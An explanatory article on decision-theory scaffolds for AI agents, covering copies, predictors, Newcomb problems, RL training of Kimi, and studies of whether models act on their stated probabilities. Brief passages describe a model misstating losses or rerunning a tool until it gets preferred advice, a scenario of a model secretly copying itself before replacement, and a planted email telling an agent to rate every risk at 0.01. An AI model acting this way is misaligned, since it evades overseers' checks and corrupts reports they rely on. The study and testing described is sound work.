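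A causal graph lets code do more of the calculation. The model draws arrows from trouble to both hiring and failure, and from hiring to failure, then supplies the rates. The code removes the arrow into hiring and applies the "do" formula, which is called back-door adjustment. This code won't use the 80-to-20 weights by accident. Du and colleagues found that letting o4-mini write code for its analysis raised its score on confounding from 41.4% to 62.0%, though weaker models often wrote code that failed. On the hardest versions of all the questions, o4-mini still scored only 32.8%.

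The graph is still the model's judgment, and the data can't always correct it. The same records would fit a graph in which the arrow between hiring and trouble points the other way, say because lenders panic when they hear that a firm has brought in a consultant. Hiring would then cause the trouble, the raw frequencies would be the causal probabilities, and the agent should not hire. The records can't show which way the arrow points, but its direction determines whether hiring is worth −18 or −26.4. Ortega and colleagues show that the same is true of the boxes, where certainty would be the right answer if opening a box determined where the prize was.

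The model must also choose which factors to adjust for, and adding more can make the estimate worse. Suppose the consultant helps only by getting firms to cut costs. If the model lists cost-cutting as a factor, the code will compare firms that hired the consultant with firms that cut costs just as much without one. It will then estimate that the consultant makes no difference and recommend against paying the fee.

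Experimental data can make it unnecessary to settle the disputed arrow. If a coin flip decides which firms get a consultant, firms already in trouble are equally common in both groups on average, so the difference in failure rates estimates the consultant's effect whatever the graph looks like. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), an agent's own past actions can serve the same purpose only if whatever normally causes the action did not influence the agent's choice. A log from an agent that hired consultants whenever the accounts looked bad would be as confounded as the managers' records.

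Experiments also require large samples. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 16% and 22.5% requires nearly 600 firms in each group. An agent that manages a single firm can't run an experiment this large, though one that tests server settings can do so in an afternoon.

Even where experiments are easy to run, the model has to decide what to try. In the repair task, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues traced where each agent went wrong. GPT-6 Astra tested the right controls in the helpful direction in 89% of cases, but found a working combination and dose in only half. Claude Opus 5.5 tested the right controls in the helpful direction in 44%. Agents that had run a working repair recommended it 95% of the time, so the models seldom misread a clear result. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them in order found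 a working repair in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. A designer could therefore hand much of the search to code as well.

The model also has to judge whether an average applies to a particular case. If the consultant's fee were 5 instead of 2, hiring would still be better on average (−21 versus −22.5), but a healthy firm would do better not to hire (−5 versus −7). No agent in the repair task handled this kind of difference well. When a treatment helped one group and harmed another, and the system also had a second fault, the best agent found a working repair 6% of the time.

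## Deciding alongside copies and predictors

If the other party is a copy of the agent, both choices come from the same model and often from the same prompt, so each is evidence about the other. An attacker, by contrast, decides whether to exploit a flaw without running the agent's code. With a copy, the scaffold needs a number for how strong the evidence is, and the model usually has to supply it.

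### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Suppose two copies of an agent share an hourly quota on an online service. Each can keep to its half of the quota or send requests at the full rate, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. If both keep to half, both finish their jobs. If both use the full rate, the service blocks them. If only one does, it finishes early and the other's job fails.

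This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy does better by defecting, which here means using the full rate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), which trained a language model on games like this one, uses these payoffs:

| This copy | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
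| Cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Defects | 2 | 0 |

The causal formula gives the other copy the same probability *q* of cooperating whatever this copy does. Cooperating is worth *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 and defecting is worth 2*q*. Defecting is therefore better by 1 point whatever *q* is, just as taking both boxes is better by a fixed amount in Newcomb's problem.

The evidential formula lets the probability depend on the choice. Let *r* be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, and suppose that it is the same whether this copy cooperates or defects. The expected utilities are

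- cooperate: *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × (−1) = 2*r* − 1
- defect: *r* × 0 + (1 − *r*) × 2 = 2 − 2*r*.

Cooperating is better when 4*r* is greater than 3, so when *r* is above 0.75.

### Four ways to work out the match

If the operator has turned off all randomness, two copies with the same prompt produce the same text. Then *r* is 1, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 0, so the evidential agent cooperates.

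Models usually sample their replies at random, though, so two copies can give different ones. Suppose the agent knows from thousands of past runs that it cooperates half the time on this prompt. The other copy samples independently, so it will cooperate half the time whatever this copy does. Then *r* is 0.5, cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth 1, so the evidential agent defects.

The agent may not know its own cooperation rate *p*. Suppose it considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it finds itself cooperating, that is evidence that *p* is high, and so that the other copy will cooperate too. The average of *p* is 1/2 and the average of *p*² is 1/3, so

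P(other cooperates | this one cooperates) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

By symmetry, the other copy defects with probability 2/3 if this one defects. When *r* is 2/3, cooperating is worth 1/3 and defecting is worth 2/3, so the agent still defects.

The policy-level formula evaluates the rate itself, since both copies will follow whatever rate the procedure gives. Each copy can then expect

*p*² × 1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × (−1) + (1 − *p*)*p* × 2 = *p*.

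The expected payoff equals the cooperation rate, so the best rate is 1 and the agent cooperates.

| What the scaffold assumes | *r* | Cooperate | Defect | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies always give the same output | 1 | 1 | 0 | Cooperate |
| Separate draws at a known rate of 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Separate draws at an unknown rate | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Defect |
| One rate chosen for both copies | not used | 1 | 0 | Cooperate |

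All but the last row use the evidential formula, so choosing that formula doesn't settle whether the agent cooperates. That also depends on how the copies produce their replies and how much the agent knows about itself. In an intermediate case, there is a 60% chance that the service gives both copies the same random seed, which makes their outputs identical, and otherwise they draw separately at 50%. Then *r* is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is just enough for cooperation.

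Good records of its past choices make the evidential agent less likely to cooperate. Suppose it starts with no idea how often it cooperates, then reads a log showing that it cooperated in nine of ten earlier runs. It should now expect the other copy to cooperate with probability 11/13 (85%) if it cooperates itself and 10/13 (77%) if it defects. Its choice hardly changes this probability, so defecting is worth 1.54 and cooperating only 0.69. The tickle defence relies on the same effect. An operator who adds a log to the prompt to inform the agent could therefore stop it from cooperating.

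### Asking for one number or two

The convenient threshold of 0.75 can mislead. Suppose both copies are known to cooperate 90% of the time and choose independently. The chance that both cooperate or both defect is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the code prompts the model with "How likely is it that the two copies make the same choice?", a well-informed model will answer 0.82. The code will then calculate a value of 0.64 for cooperating and 0.36 for defecting, and will cooperate.

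This is a mistake under the evidential formula. The other copy cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever this one does, so cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting is worth 1.8. The copies often match because both usually cooperate, and neither copy's choice is evidence about the other's. The code should request the probability that the other copy cooperates if this one cooperates, and the probability that it cooperates if this one defects. Cooperating is better with these payoffs when the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.5.

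The mistake would also be hard to notice from the results, because two copies that both made it would earn 1 point each, while two copies that did the sum correctly would earn nothing. Whether the operator should want the correct sum is part of the old dispute over which formula to use, but a badly worded question in a scaffold shouldn't settle that dispute.

Higher stakes change the policy-level answer as well. An appendix to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* considers raising the lone defector's payoff from 2 to 4. If each copy cooperates with probability *p*, its expected payoff becomes 3*p* − 2*p*², which is highest when *p* is 75%. Each copy then expects 1.125, compared with 1 if both always cooperate. A model may not be able to randomise reliably on its own, so the appendix suggests giving it a tool that produces random numbers. A scaffold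 could easily do this in ordinary code after computing the best rate. The copies would have to draw separately, because with a shared seed they would always make the same choice, and cooperating 75% of the time would earn each an average of only 0.75.

### What models know about these problems

DTBench (the Decision Theory Benchmark), from the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, is the most thorough test of how models reason about copies and predictors. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes 407 multiple-choice questions that test whether a model can reason correctly about situations in which someone predicts its behaviour or it interacts with copies or near-copies of itself. Another 130 questions ask about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Cooper checked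 them all.

The research institute Epoch AI, which republishes the results, says random guessing would score 40% on the 407 questions and the highest achievable score is at or close to 100%. It leaves the attitude questions out of the score because they have no objectively correct answers. Claude Fable 5 scored 98% in August 2026, with Claude Opus 5 answering the questions Fable refused. The strongest models therefore have little room left to improve on this test.

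This means a scaffold designer can probably name a decision theory in the prompt and have a strong model work out correctly what the theory recommends. That is useful if the model does the whole calculation itself. It helps less when the code does the calculation and needs a probability, because a working agent may have to find out whether the program it is connected to is a copy, rather than being told how they are related, as it can be in a question.

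*Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās* ("The decision-theoretic behaviour of large language models in Newcomb-like problems"), a University of Latvia thesis, gives a reason to check even the first of these abilities. It used a program to vary the themes and payoffs of 64 problems and collected 5,760 answers from 15 models. The models answered 93.8% of the questions about evidential decision theory correctly, but only 48.7% of those about causal decision theory. If weaker models tend to give the evidential answer whichever theory they are asked about, a prompt for a causal probability may well return an evidential one. The difference from DTBench's 98% might be due to the models, since the thesis averages over 15 of them, or to the questions.

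The models in the thesis also preferred the evidential recommendation 84% of the time. This fits a 2024 finding by Oesterheld and others that more capable models were more likely to take one box. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) summarises that finding and suggests several explanations, including that the models learned the answer from people who write about decision theory online and that the models have converged on the truth. It is hard to tell these explanations apart by asking more questions of the same kind.

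An "evidential" answer may also come from policy-level reasoning, because evidential and policy-level reasoning agree on most problems with copies and predictors. In the discussion under the Kimi post, one of DTBench's developers says they would like to add questions that separate the two, and attributes the lack of such questions partly to the project's initial scope. When the experimenters asked for a favourite theory without giving a list, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in all 100 runs. A reader objects that this might only be a guess about the user, since people who ask about so obscure a theory usually like it. That seems a fair objection to treating any of these answers as a model's settled view.

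### The same expected values and opposite choices

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an informal test from early 2026 that shows why it matters who does the last step of the calculation. Four American models (Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2) and three Chinese models (Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max) all took one box when asked for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem. They were then asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Gemini kept its answer but became much less confident, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer when asked again.

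DeepSeek assumed that the predictor was right 99% of the time and wrote out the sums:

- one box: 0.99 × 1,001 = 990.99
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 = 1,010.01.

It then chose both boxes, with 95% confidence. Grok arrived at the same figures, about $990 and $1,010, and kept to one box.

The post calls Grok's choice more principled and DeepSeek's more rational in a narrow sense, but it is hard to find a principle that supports Grok's. The sums use the evidential formula, under which taking both boxes has the higher expected utility in this version of the problem at 99% accuracy. Under the causal formula, taking both boxes always does. The policy-level formula gives the same figures as the evidential one if the predictor works by running the agent's own procedure. Grok may have been following a rule such as "take one box in Newcomb's problem", which is good advice only when the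 opaque box can hold much more than the other.

Claude also stayed with one box, but for a sound reason. It compared $1,001 with $1,000, which are the right amounts if the predictor is never wrong. The evidential formula favors one box only when the predictor's accuracy is above 2,001/2,002, or about 99.95%, so Claude and DeepSeek could have been using the same formula with different assumptions about the predictor.

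Using code to compare the values would have removed the disagreement between DeepSeek and Grok, because code always picks 1,010.01 over 990.99. It would not have removed the disagreement between Claude and DeepSeek, which came from their different assumptions about the predictor's accuracy. A scaffold that let the model set the accuracy would still have taken one box with Claude and both boxes with DeepSeek.

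This was a single, very small exploration, however. The writer mostly gave each model one prompt, so Grok might well have chosen both boxes on another run. The models were tested through the ordinary chat products, two of them on an account that may have had personal settings. The follow-up questions came in the same conversations, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones. The exploration had no control condition, and the writer says that a rigorous version would repeat the questions thousands of times.

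The same writer also tried the smoking lesion, a problem in which a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Every model that answered chose to smoke, though Kimi did so with little confidence. A simple evidential agent would refuse, because smoking is evidence that it has the gene. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box and smoking, but an evidential agent that uses the tickle defence could also smoke, so the two answers together don't show which theory a model follows.

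### Training a model to defect against itself

Further training can change a model's answers to such questions. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tested this on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The experimenters wrote 32 prompts, each a one-shot dilemma between the model and another instance with the same weights and prompt. Some were stories about rival shops, fishing boats or programs that share a quota. Others hid the game inside a trivial task, such as naming a colour, where two warm colours counted as cooperation. Half the prompts gave a lone defector 2 points, and the other half gave it 10. None mentioned decision theory or the prisoner's dilemma, though Kimi reliably recognised the game.

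At each training step, Kimi answered a prompt 16 times. The experimenters scored each answer by the average points it would earn against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate and the payoffs are the same as in the quota example.

| Answer | Points against the other 15 | Average | Compared with the group's 0.75 |
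| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 11 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 7 | 0.47 | −0.28 |
| Defect | 12 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 24 | 1.60 | +0.85 |

Training makes the cooperating answers less likely and the defecting ones more likely at any mix of the two, and stops doing so only when all 16 answers agree. An answer gets no credit for the fact that the weights that produced it also made the other 15 more cooperative. Training treats those 15 as fixed, just as the causal formula treats the other copy. Bell and colleagues had already shown that a broad class of reinforcement learners can settle only on causal policies in problems of this kind.

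With these payoffs, the average score equals the cooperation rate, so it falls as training goes on. Several readers found this absurd, and one compared it to brain damage. The reply was that standard reinforcement learning improves the model against a fixed opponent, and that the final Kimi would beat the original one. Both sides have the arithmetic right, but an operator who wants copies to do well together needs a different score, and one suggestion in the discussion is the team's total. In the quota example, two cooperators earn 2 in total, a mixed pair 1 and two defectors 0. Each copy adds 1 to the total by cooperating, whatever the other does, so even the causal formula favors cooperating.

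Training of this kind was expected to produce defection, but it also changed the views Kimi expressed about decision theory, which was a new finding. When asked 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, the trained model named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as the original had. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 switched the other way. That is a net switch on about 32% of the questions where the original model had agreed only with the evidential theory. Only 3 of the 24 questions were dilemmas against copies, so the effect extended well beyond the game used in training. Of the rest, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 involved a stag hunt, and 3 were abstract.

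The new opinion depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 runs before training and 18 of 20 after. It answered yes in 0 of 20 runs both before and after training when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favour taking one box, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma. In its reasoning about the LessWrong question, the trained model tended to come around to the view that cooperation is rational.

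Some readers doubt that the training had much to do with causal reasoning. It rewards each answer for beating the group's average, so gains and losses within a group always cancel out, and the model is not learning from quite the same game the prompt describes. A follower of functional decision theory who understood this might also defect. Kimi could have simply learned to defect, then moved towards the theory most often associated with defecting. Its stated views would still have changed, but we would learn more about associations in the training text than about decision procedures.

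The experimenters claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple set-up so that the effect would be easy to produce, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train a commercial model on copies of this exact game. The pressure in ordinary multi-agent training may be much weaker and noisier, although there may also be far more of it, and deliberate training on decision theory might easily cancel it. The trend among models released so far is the opposite, with more capable models less likely to favor the causal theory. One of DTBench's developers takes this as a sign that companies aren't yet doing much relevant training.

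### The same code with a retrained model

Nobody seems to have put the two versions of Kimi into an expected-utility scaffold, so we can only infer what would happen. Suppose the code uses the evidential formula for the quota game and asks the model how likely the other copy is to match each choice. The original model might answer 0.95 for both choices, which makes cooperating worth 0.9 and defecting 0.1. If the retrained model answers 0.5 for both, cooperating is worth 0 and defecting 1. Replacing the original model with the retrained one would then switch the agent from cooperating to defecting, even though the code, the payoffs and the threshold of 0.75 stayed the same.

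The printed examples of Kimi's reasoning make this plausible. In a version of the game where two market stalls can each hold or cut their prices, Kimi wrote out the payoffs correctly at the start and end of training. At the start, it concluded that the same weights and prompt would lead to the same choice. At the end, it again noted that the other stall ran the same model, but concluded that its own choice couldn't influence the other's. Its handling of the link between the copies had changed, and a scaffold would still rely on the model for that part. However, these are single samples, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its answer.

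An auditor would have trouble calling either number wrong. The original Kimi assumed that identical models give identical outputs, which is false for copies that sample their replies separately, as they did in this experiment. A value of 0.5 would be right for copies known to cooperate half the time. The retrained model could therefore justify its answer with a true statement about random sampling, and the log would look better than it did before retraining.

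Another possibility is that the training changed which theory Kimi favours but not its probabilities. A scaffold would then protect the agent from the change, since the code never prompts the model to pick a theory. This is easy to test by prompting both versions for the two conditional probabilities on the same 32 prompts, without asking them to choose, and checking whether the answers differ. The test should use several wordings, given how much the mention of LessWrong mattered.

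An operator who knows that both agents run the same scaffold can avoid the problem by writing that fact into the code. The policy-level formula then requires no estimate of *r*, and the code cooperates because 1 is more than 0. This works only when the operator controls both sides. If the other agent runs an older version of the model or another firm's prompt, somebody has to judge whether that counts as the same procedure, and the model may be the only one able to.

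Measuring how often the copies cooperate doesn't remove the need to choose a formula either. The code could run the model 1,000 times on the prompt and find that it cooperates 900 times, which would estimate the cooperation rate much better than the model could in words. But once the rate is known and each copy's choice is sampled independently, the evidential formula favors defecting, as it did at 50%, while the policy-level formula still favors raising the rate from 90% to 100%.

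## Making the action follow the calculation, and testing that it does

An agent can leave a server unpatched even after its scaffold has computed that patching is the best option. Designers have three main ways to turn the result into a command. The model can do the whole calculation in its own text and then act, as in Marom's UtilityMax. Code can do the calculation and return advice, which the model reads before it acts. Or code can do the calculation and carry out the best option itself.

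| Design | What compares the options | What the model still controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model calculates in its text | The model | Every step, including the action |
| Code advises | Code | When to call the tool, how to describe the case, whether to run it again, whether to follow the advice |
| Code executes | Code | The description and the estimates, and also when to start or repeat the calculation if the designer allows it |

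The tool's advice may not determine the action even if the model never openly rejects it. The model may not call the tool at all. It may enter the loss from a break-in as 100 instead of 200, which raises the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 and changes the advice to "wait" at a probability of 0.08. It may also rerun the tool and act on a later result. Suppose one in five of its probability estimates falls below 0.05. A single run then recommends waiting 20% of the time, but a model that makes up to five runs and acts on the first "wait" will wait 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. The model may do this without intending to cheat, because checking a surprising result is often sensible. Code can prevent selective reruns by logging every run and using the average estimate, and it can prevent misstated losses by reading the losses from a file that the model can't edit.

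These problems remain when code carries out the choice but the model decides when to start the calculation. If a vulnerability scanner instead starts the calculation for every flaw it finds, the model can't skip any. But code won't detect that a patch is for the wrong version of the software, or that waiting a day would be better than both listed options. A reasonable compromise is to let the model stop the command and refer the case to a person, but not choose a different action itself.

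Leaving the model to decide when it needs a tool is risky. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models trivia questions and a search tool that the prompt described as reliably correct, and told them to search only when unsure. They measured each model's confidence in a separate conversation. A model that consistently searched more often as its confidence fell would score 1. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and two of the smaller models scored near 0 under one of the two confidence measures. The strongest models tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones may do better. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. An agent that runs the calculation only when it is unsure might therefore run it least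 often near the end of a long task.

### Small models that contradict their own probabilities

Yamin and colleagues ran the most detailed test of models that do the whole calculation themselves. They took 20 public datasets on subjects such as loans, hospital readmissions, machine failures and spam, and turned ten records from each into short descriptions. One describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to support a student who then drops out. Under the threshold rule, the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 0.091.

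Each of the 200 cases appeared with five pairs of costs, giving thresholds from 0.091 to 0.909, and each pair appeared in eight wordings. Two wordings described an intervention or an insurance policy, two a bet or a contract, and two a choice between a sure payment and a larger conditional one. The other two gave only the relative sizes of the costs or rewards. Each combination was run twice, for a total of 200 × 5 × 8 × 2 = 16,000 decision prompts for each way of prompting a model. The six models were small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

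The design separates belief shift from belief-action mismatch. The researchers first asked the model only for the probability and averaged five answers. In a new conversation, the model saw the payoffs, stated the probability again and chose an action. Suppose it puts the student's risk at 0.30 in the first conversation but at 0.05 in the second, and then offers no support. Its belief has shifted by 0.25, but the action matches the new belief. If it had repeated 0.30 and still offered no support, there would have been a mismatch without a shift. The student gets no support in either case, so the designer can't tell from the action alone which error to fix.

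When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, a quarter to a half of their choices contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply, and model size made little difference. Random choices would contradict it half the time. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the rate fell to 5–8% for Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models, but was still 15–50% for the smaller models.

The payoffs also changed the stated probabilities, by 0.16 to 0.24 on average without reasoning and by 0.10 to 0.27 with reasoning or worked examples. These figures allow for the fact that a model's answers vary anyway. If single answers have a standard deviation of σ in both conversations, chance alone produces an average gap of

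√(2/π) × √(σ² + σ²/5),

which is 0.044 when σ is 0.05. Yamin and colleagues remove this part by subtracting the squares, so a measured gap of 0.20 would become √(0.20² − 0.044²), or 0.195. Chance therefore explains little of a shift this large.

A scaffold can avoid both errors by asking for the probability in a separate conversation and having code apply the threshold rule. The code still needs the two costs, and the model may have to find them in the text. For example, the student's case could offer a choice between receiving a flat fee of 100 and receiving 1,100 only if the student drops out. If the student does drop out, having chosen the flat fee costs 1,000, the difference between the payments, rather than 1,100.

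### Training the models, and checking for missing costs

Yamin and colleagues trained the models further on examples of consistent decisions. Each example used the model's own earlier average as the correct probability and the action implied by that average as the correct action. The training therefore taught the models to act on their beliefs, but was not designed to make those beliefs more accurate. The researchers left five datasets out of the examples, and each training run also left out two wordings.

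Training without written reasoning reduced mismatches for every model, and the gain carried over well to new subjects. For five of the six models, the mismatch rate was at most 3 percentage points higher on new subjects than on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower. The gain carried over less well to new payoff formats. When the training examples left out a whole type of format, such as both bets and contracts, the mismatch rate was still 16 to 43%.

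Training with written reasoning brought mismatches below 2% for the three models that already reasoned best, but only on familiar wordings. On unfamiliar wordings, two of these three and one smaller model did worse than they had with step-by-step prompting before training. By contrast, after training without written reasoning, new wordings increased belief shifts by at most 0.02, while new subjects doubled or tripled them. A designer who trains a model this way should therefore test it on both new payoff formats and new subjects.

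The researchers also tested how the models handled missing costs by replacing one or both costs, in half of the cases, with irrelevant sentences of similar length, such as "The intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out." The correct response in those cases was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Without reasoning, the untrained models were right in only 11 to 43% of all cases, below the 50% they would have scored by always answering that nothing was missing.

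Training fixed most of this, but a single model that had learned to check for missing costs still chose wrongly in 12 to 27% of cases where none were missing. Yamin and colleagues therefore built a *routed system* from two trained models. The first checks whether any costs are missing and answers without written reasoning. If any are, the process stops. Otherwise, the second model reasons through the decision.

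| System | Identifies what is missing, if anything | Also decides correctly when nothing is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, no reasoning | 11–43% | At most 30% |
| One trained model, no reasoning | 85–99.7% | 78–94% |
| Routed system | 85–99.7% (same check) | 88–99% for five of the six models |

For the remaining model, the smallest Gemma, the routed system scored within two points of the single trained model.

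This is good evidence for separating the check from the decision. An expected-utility scaffold could replace the second model with code, so that the choice would always be consistent with the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues did not test this, and it would still depend on reading the costs correctly. Their cases also had only two options and two costs, so a model that passes might still miss a cost in a longer problem. They leave larger models to future work.

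### Larger models

Larger models are more consistent, but not in every kind of test. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. It gave the models no utilities, so it couldn't show that any single choice was wrong. But in all 16 combinations of model and task, the choices contained evidence about the illness that the stated probabilities omitted. Using the choice as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5 or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama.

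These differences are small for the strongest models, but they are a reason not to have code override the model's choice, especially on the heart-disease task, where the reduction was between 10 and 22%. A designer could also ask the model for its own choice, without acting on it, and have a person review cases where it differs from the code's.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, stated the utilities, but the models mostly failed to use them. For each exam question, a model could answer, earning 1 point if right and losing λ points if wrong, or abstain and score 0. Answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The ten models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose to 100. Explicitly instructing them to use their confidence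 when deciding made almost no difference.

Their stated confidence also stayed about the same as the penalty rose, so they showed little of the belief shift that Yamin and colleagues found in small models. The researchers could therefore take the confidence that each model had stated and apply the threshold in code. These are results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more and scores adjusted for the size of the penalty:

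| Model | Its own choices | Threshold applied by code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |

This is strong evidence for having code take the last step, because every model's score improved without any new information. However, even with the code, all ten models scored below 0, the score for abstaining from every question. Applying the right rule removed much of the loss. The rest came from the models' overconfidence, which made the code answer questions it should have skipped.

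Pal and colleagues found large mismatches between models' stated probabilities and their bets. The models first bet on a fair coin at unfair odds, which GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models did perfectly. They then bet on forecasting questions that had opened after their training data ended. The prompt included the market's odds and an instruction to bet in line with the model's beliefs. No model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases.

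Judging by the coin test, the stronger models could probably do the arithmetic. They may have changed their estimates after seeing the market's odds, but moving partway towards those odds doesn't change which side is the better bet. If a model estimates 0.6 and the market's probability is 0.3, "yes" is the better bet at any estimate between the two. One possible explanation is that the models bet on the outcome they considered more likely, whatever the price. A model with an estimate of 0.6 would then bet "yes" even when the market's probability was 0.8, which makes "no" the better bet.

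Making a model's probabilities more accurate may not make its actions follow its calculations. Across Pal and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between a model's calibration and the consistency of its actions averaged only 0.17, though this figure is rough because it is based on seven models.

### Values that agents represent but do not use

An agent can also choose badly when it has the information for a good choice. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three open models shop on a simulated website and find their way through a small maze, where they saw only the neighbouring squares at each step. The researchers fitted a linear formula that ranked the possible actions from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. At 34 to 58% of the decision points in the maze, the formula identified the best move and the model chose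 a worse one. The reverse happened in at most 1.8% of cases. On the shopping site, the corresponding figures were 40 to 44% and 8 to 13%.

This doesn't prove that the models knew the best move and ignored it, because the researchers fitted the formula using the correct values, and it may combine information that the models never combined themselves. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* makes this objection to such methods in general. Luo and colleagues found some evidence that the information can affect behaviour. When they used it to adjust the activations while the agent was shopping, Qwen2.5-32B's average score rose from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1.

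These results suggest that a model that chooses a bad action may still have good estimates. A scaffold that asks for the estimates separately might therefore get better actions from the same model. However, the model may not be able to state in words a value that a formula can extract from its activations, and most scaffolds receive only words.

### How much the scaffold changes

One large study seems to suggest that scaffolds hardly matter. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown chemicals. They combined three language models with two scaffolds and fitted a statistical model to the success rates. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold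 for 1.5%.

The paper's abstract attributes the 41.4% to the "base model", but the figure is for reasoning ability, which the researchers measured with separate questions in each area. The 1.5% is also easy to misread, because the two scaffolds were very similar. In both, the model chose an action, received the result and chose again. They differed in whether the model wrote its tool calls as ordinary text or in a structured format. The study shows that this difference in format mattered little. It does not test what happens when code makes the decision.

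Bigger changes to a scaffold can have much larger effects. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites a change that raised a model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%.

The science study is more worrying for scaffolds that only give advice. In 68% of the runs that Ríos-García and colleagues analysed, the agent obtained some evidence and continued without using it. The model receives a calculator's advice as another tool result, so it may fail to use that too. Detailed advice worked well in Vatsa and Eiers's telephone-support test, but that advice specified every message, while the agents in the science study had to work out what a result implied.

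### From questionnaires to working agents

Most of these experiments record a model's answer to a short question. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such answers are poor evidence about an agent built from the same model. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that a new version will replace it tomorrow, and answers whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would come across the news in an email, among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and lists of files, and nothing would suggest copying itself as an option.

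They point to four differences between an agent and a model that answers questions. The agent's inputs are longer and messier, it has many more possible actions, it sees the results of what it does, and its scaffold adds memory and planning. They cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried out the same requests when acting as agents. They call this evidence preliminary and consider the question open.

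Their argument is about safety and values, and they cite *Utility Engineering* as an example of the problem. It seems to apply just as well to decision theory. A model that recommends taking one box in a questionnaire may not take one box when it has to notice by itself that another program is predicting it.

The argument is weaker when code makes the decision, because the scaffold then questions the model with short prompts and a fixed answer format. If a test uses the same prompt, the probability it measures should be similar to the one the model gives in use. But if the prompt also includes the agent's log, a long or misleading log could change the answer. For example, an email in the log might contain an instruction to rate every risk at 0.01. Tests should therefore use the complete scaffold and a realistic log, with the real commands disabled.

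### Five tests for the whole scaffold

Each test makes one change and compares the results with unchanged runs, because the action can vary even without a change. If the model's estimates for the server average 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 7% of them will fall below 0.05, causing the agent to wait. More runs put a tighter limit on the failure rate. An agent that passes 20 runs out of 20 could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Passing 100 out of 100 lowers that limit to 3%.

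One test is to overwrite a probability. Suppose the model estimates 0.08, and the tester replaces this with 0.04 before the calculation continues. If code carries out the choice, the agent should wait in every run. If the replacement is 0.06, the agent should still patch, because 0.06 is on the same side of the threshold as 0.08. If code only gives advice, patching at 0.04 means that something other than the calculation determined the action. The model may have good reason to reject a number that contradicts the evidence, so the replacement should be one that it sometimes gives by itself. If the model does the whole calculation in its text, the tester can edit the number in a partial answer and let the model continue, where the provider allows this.

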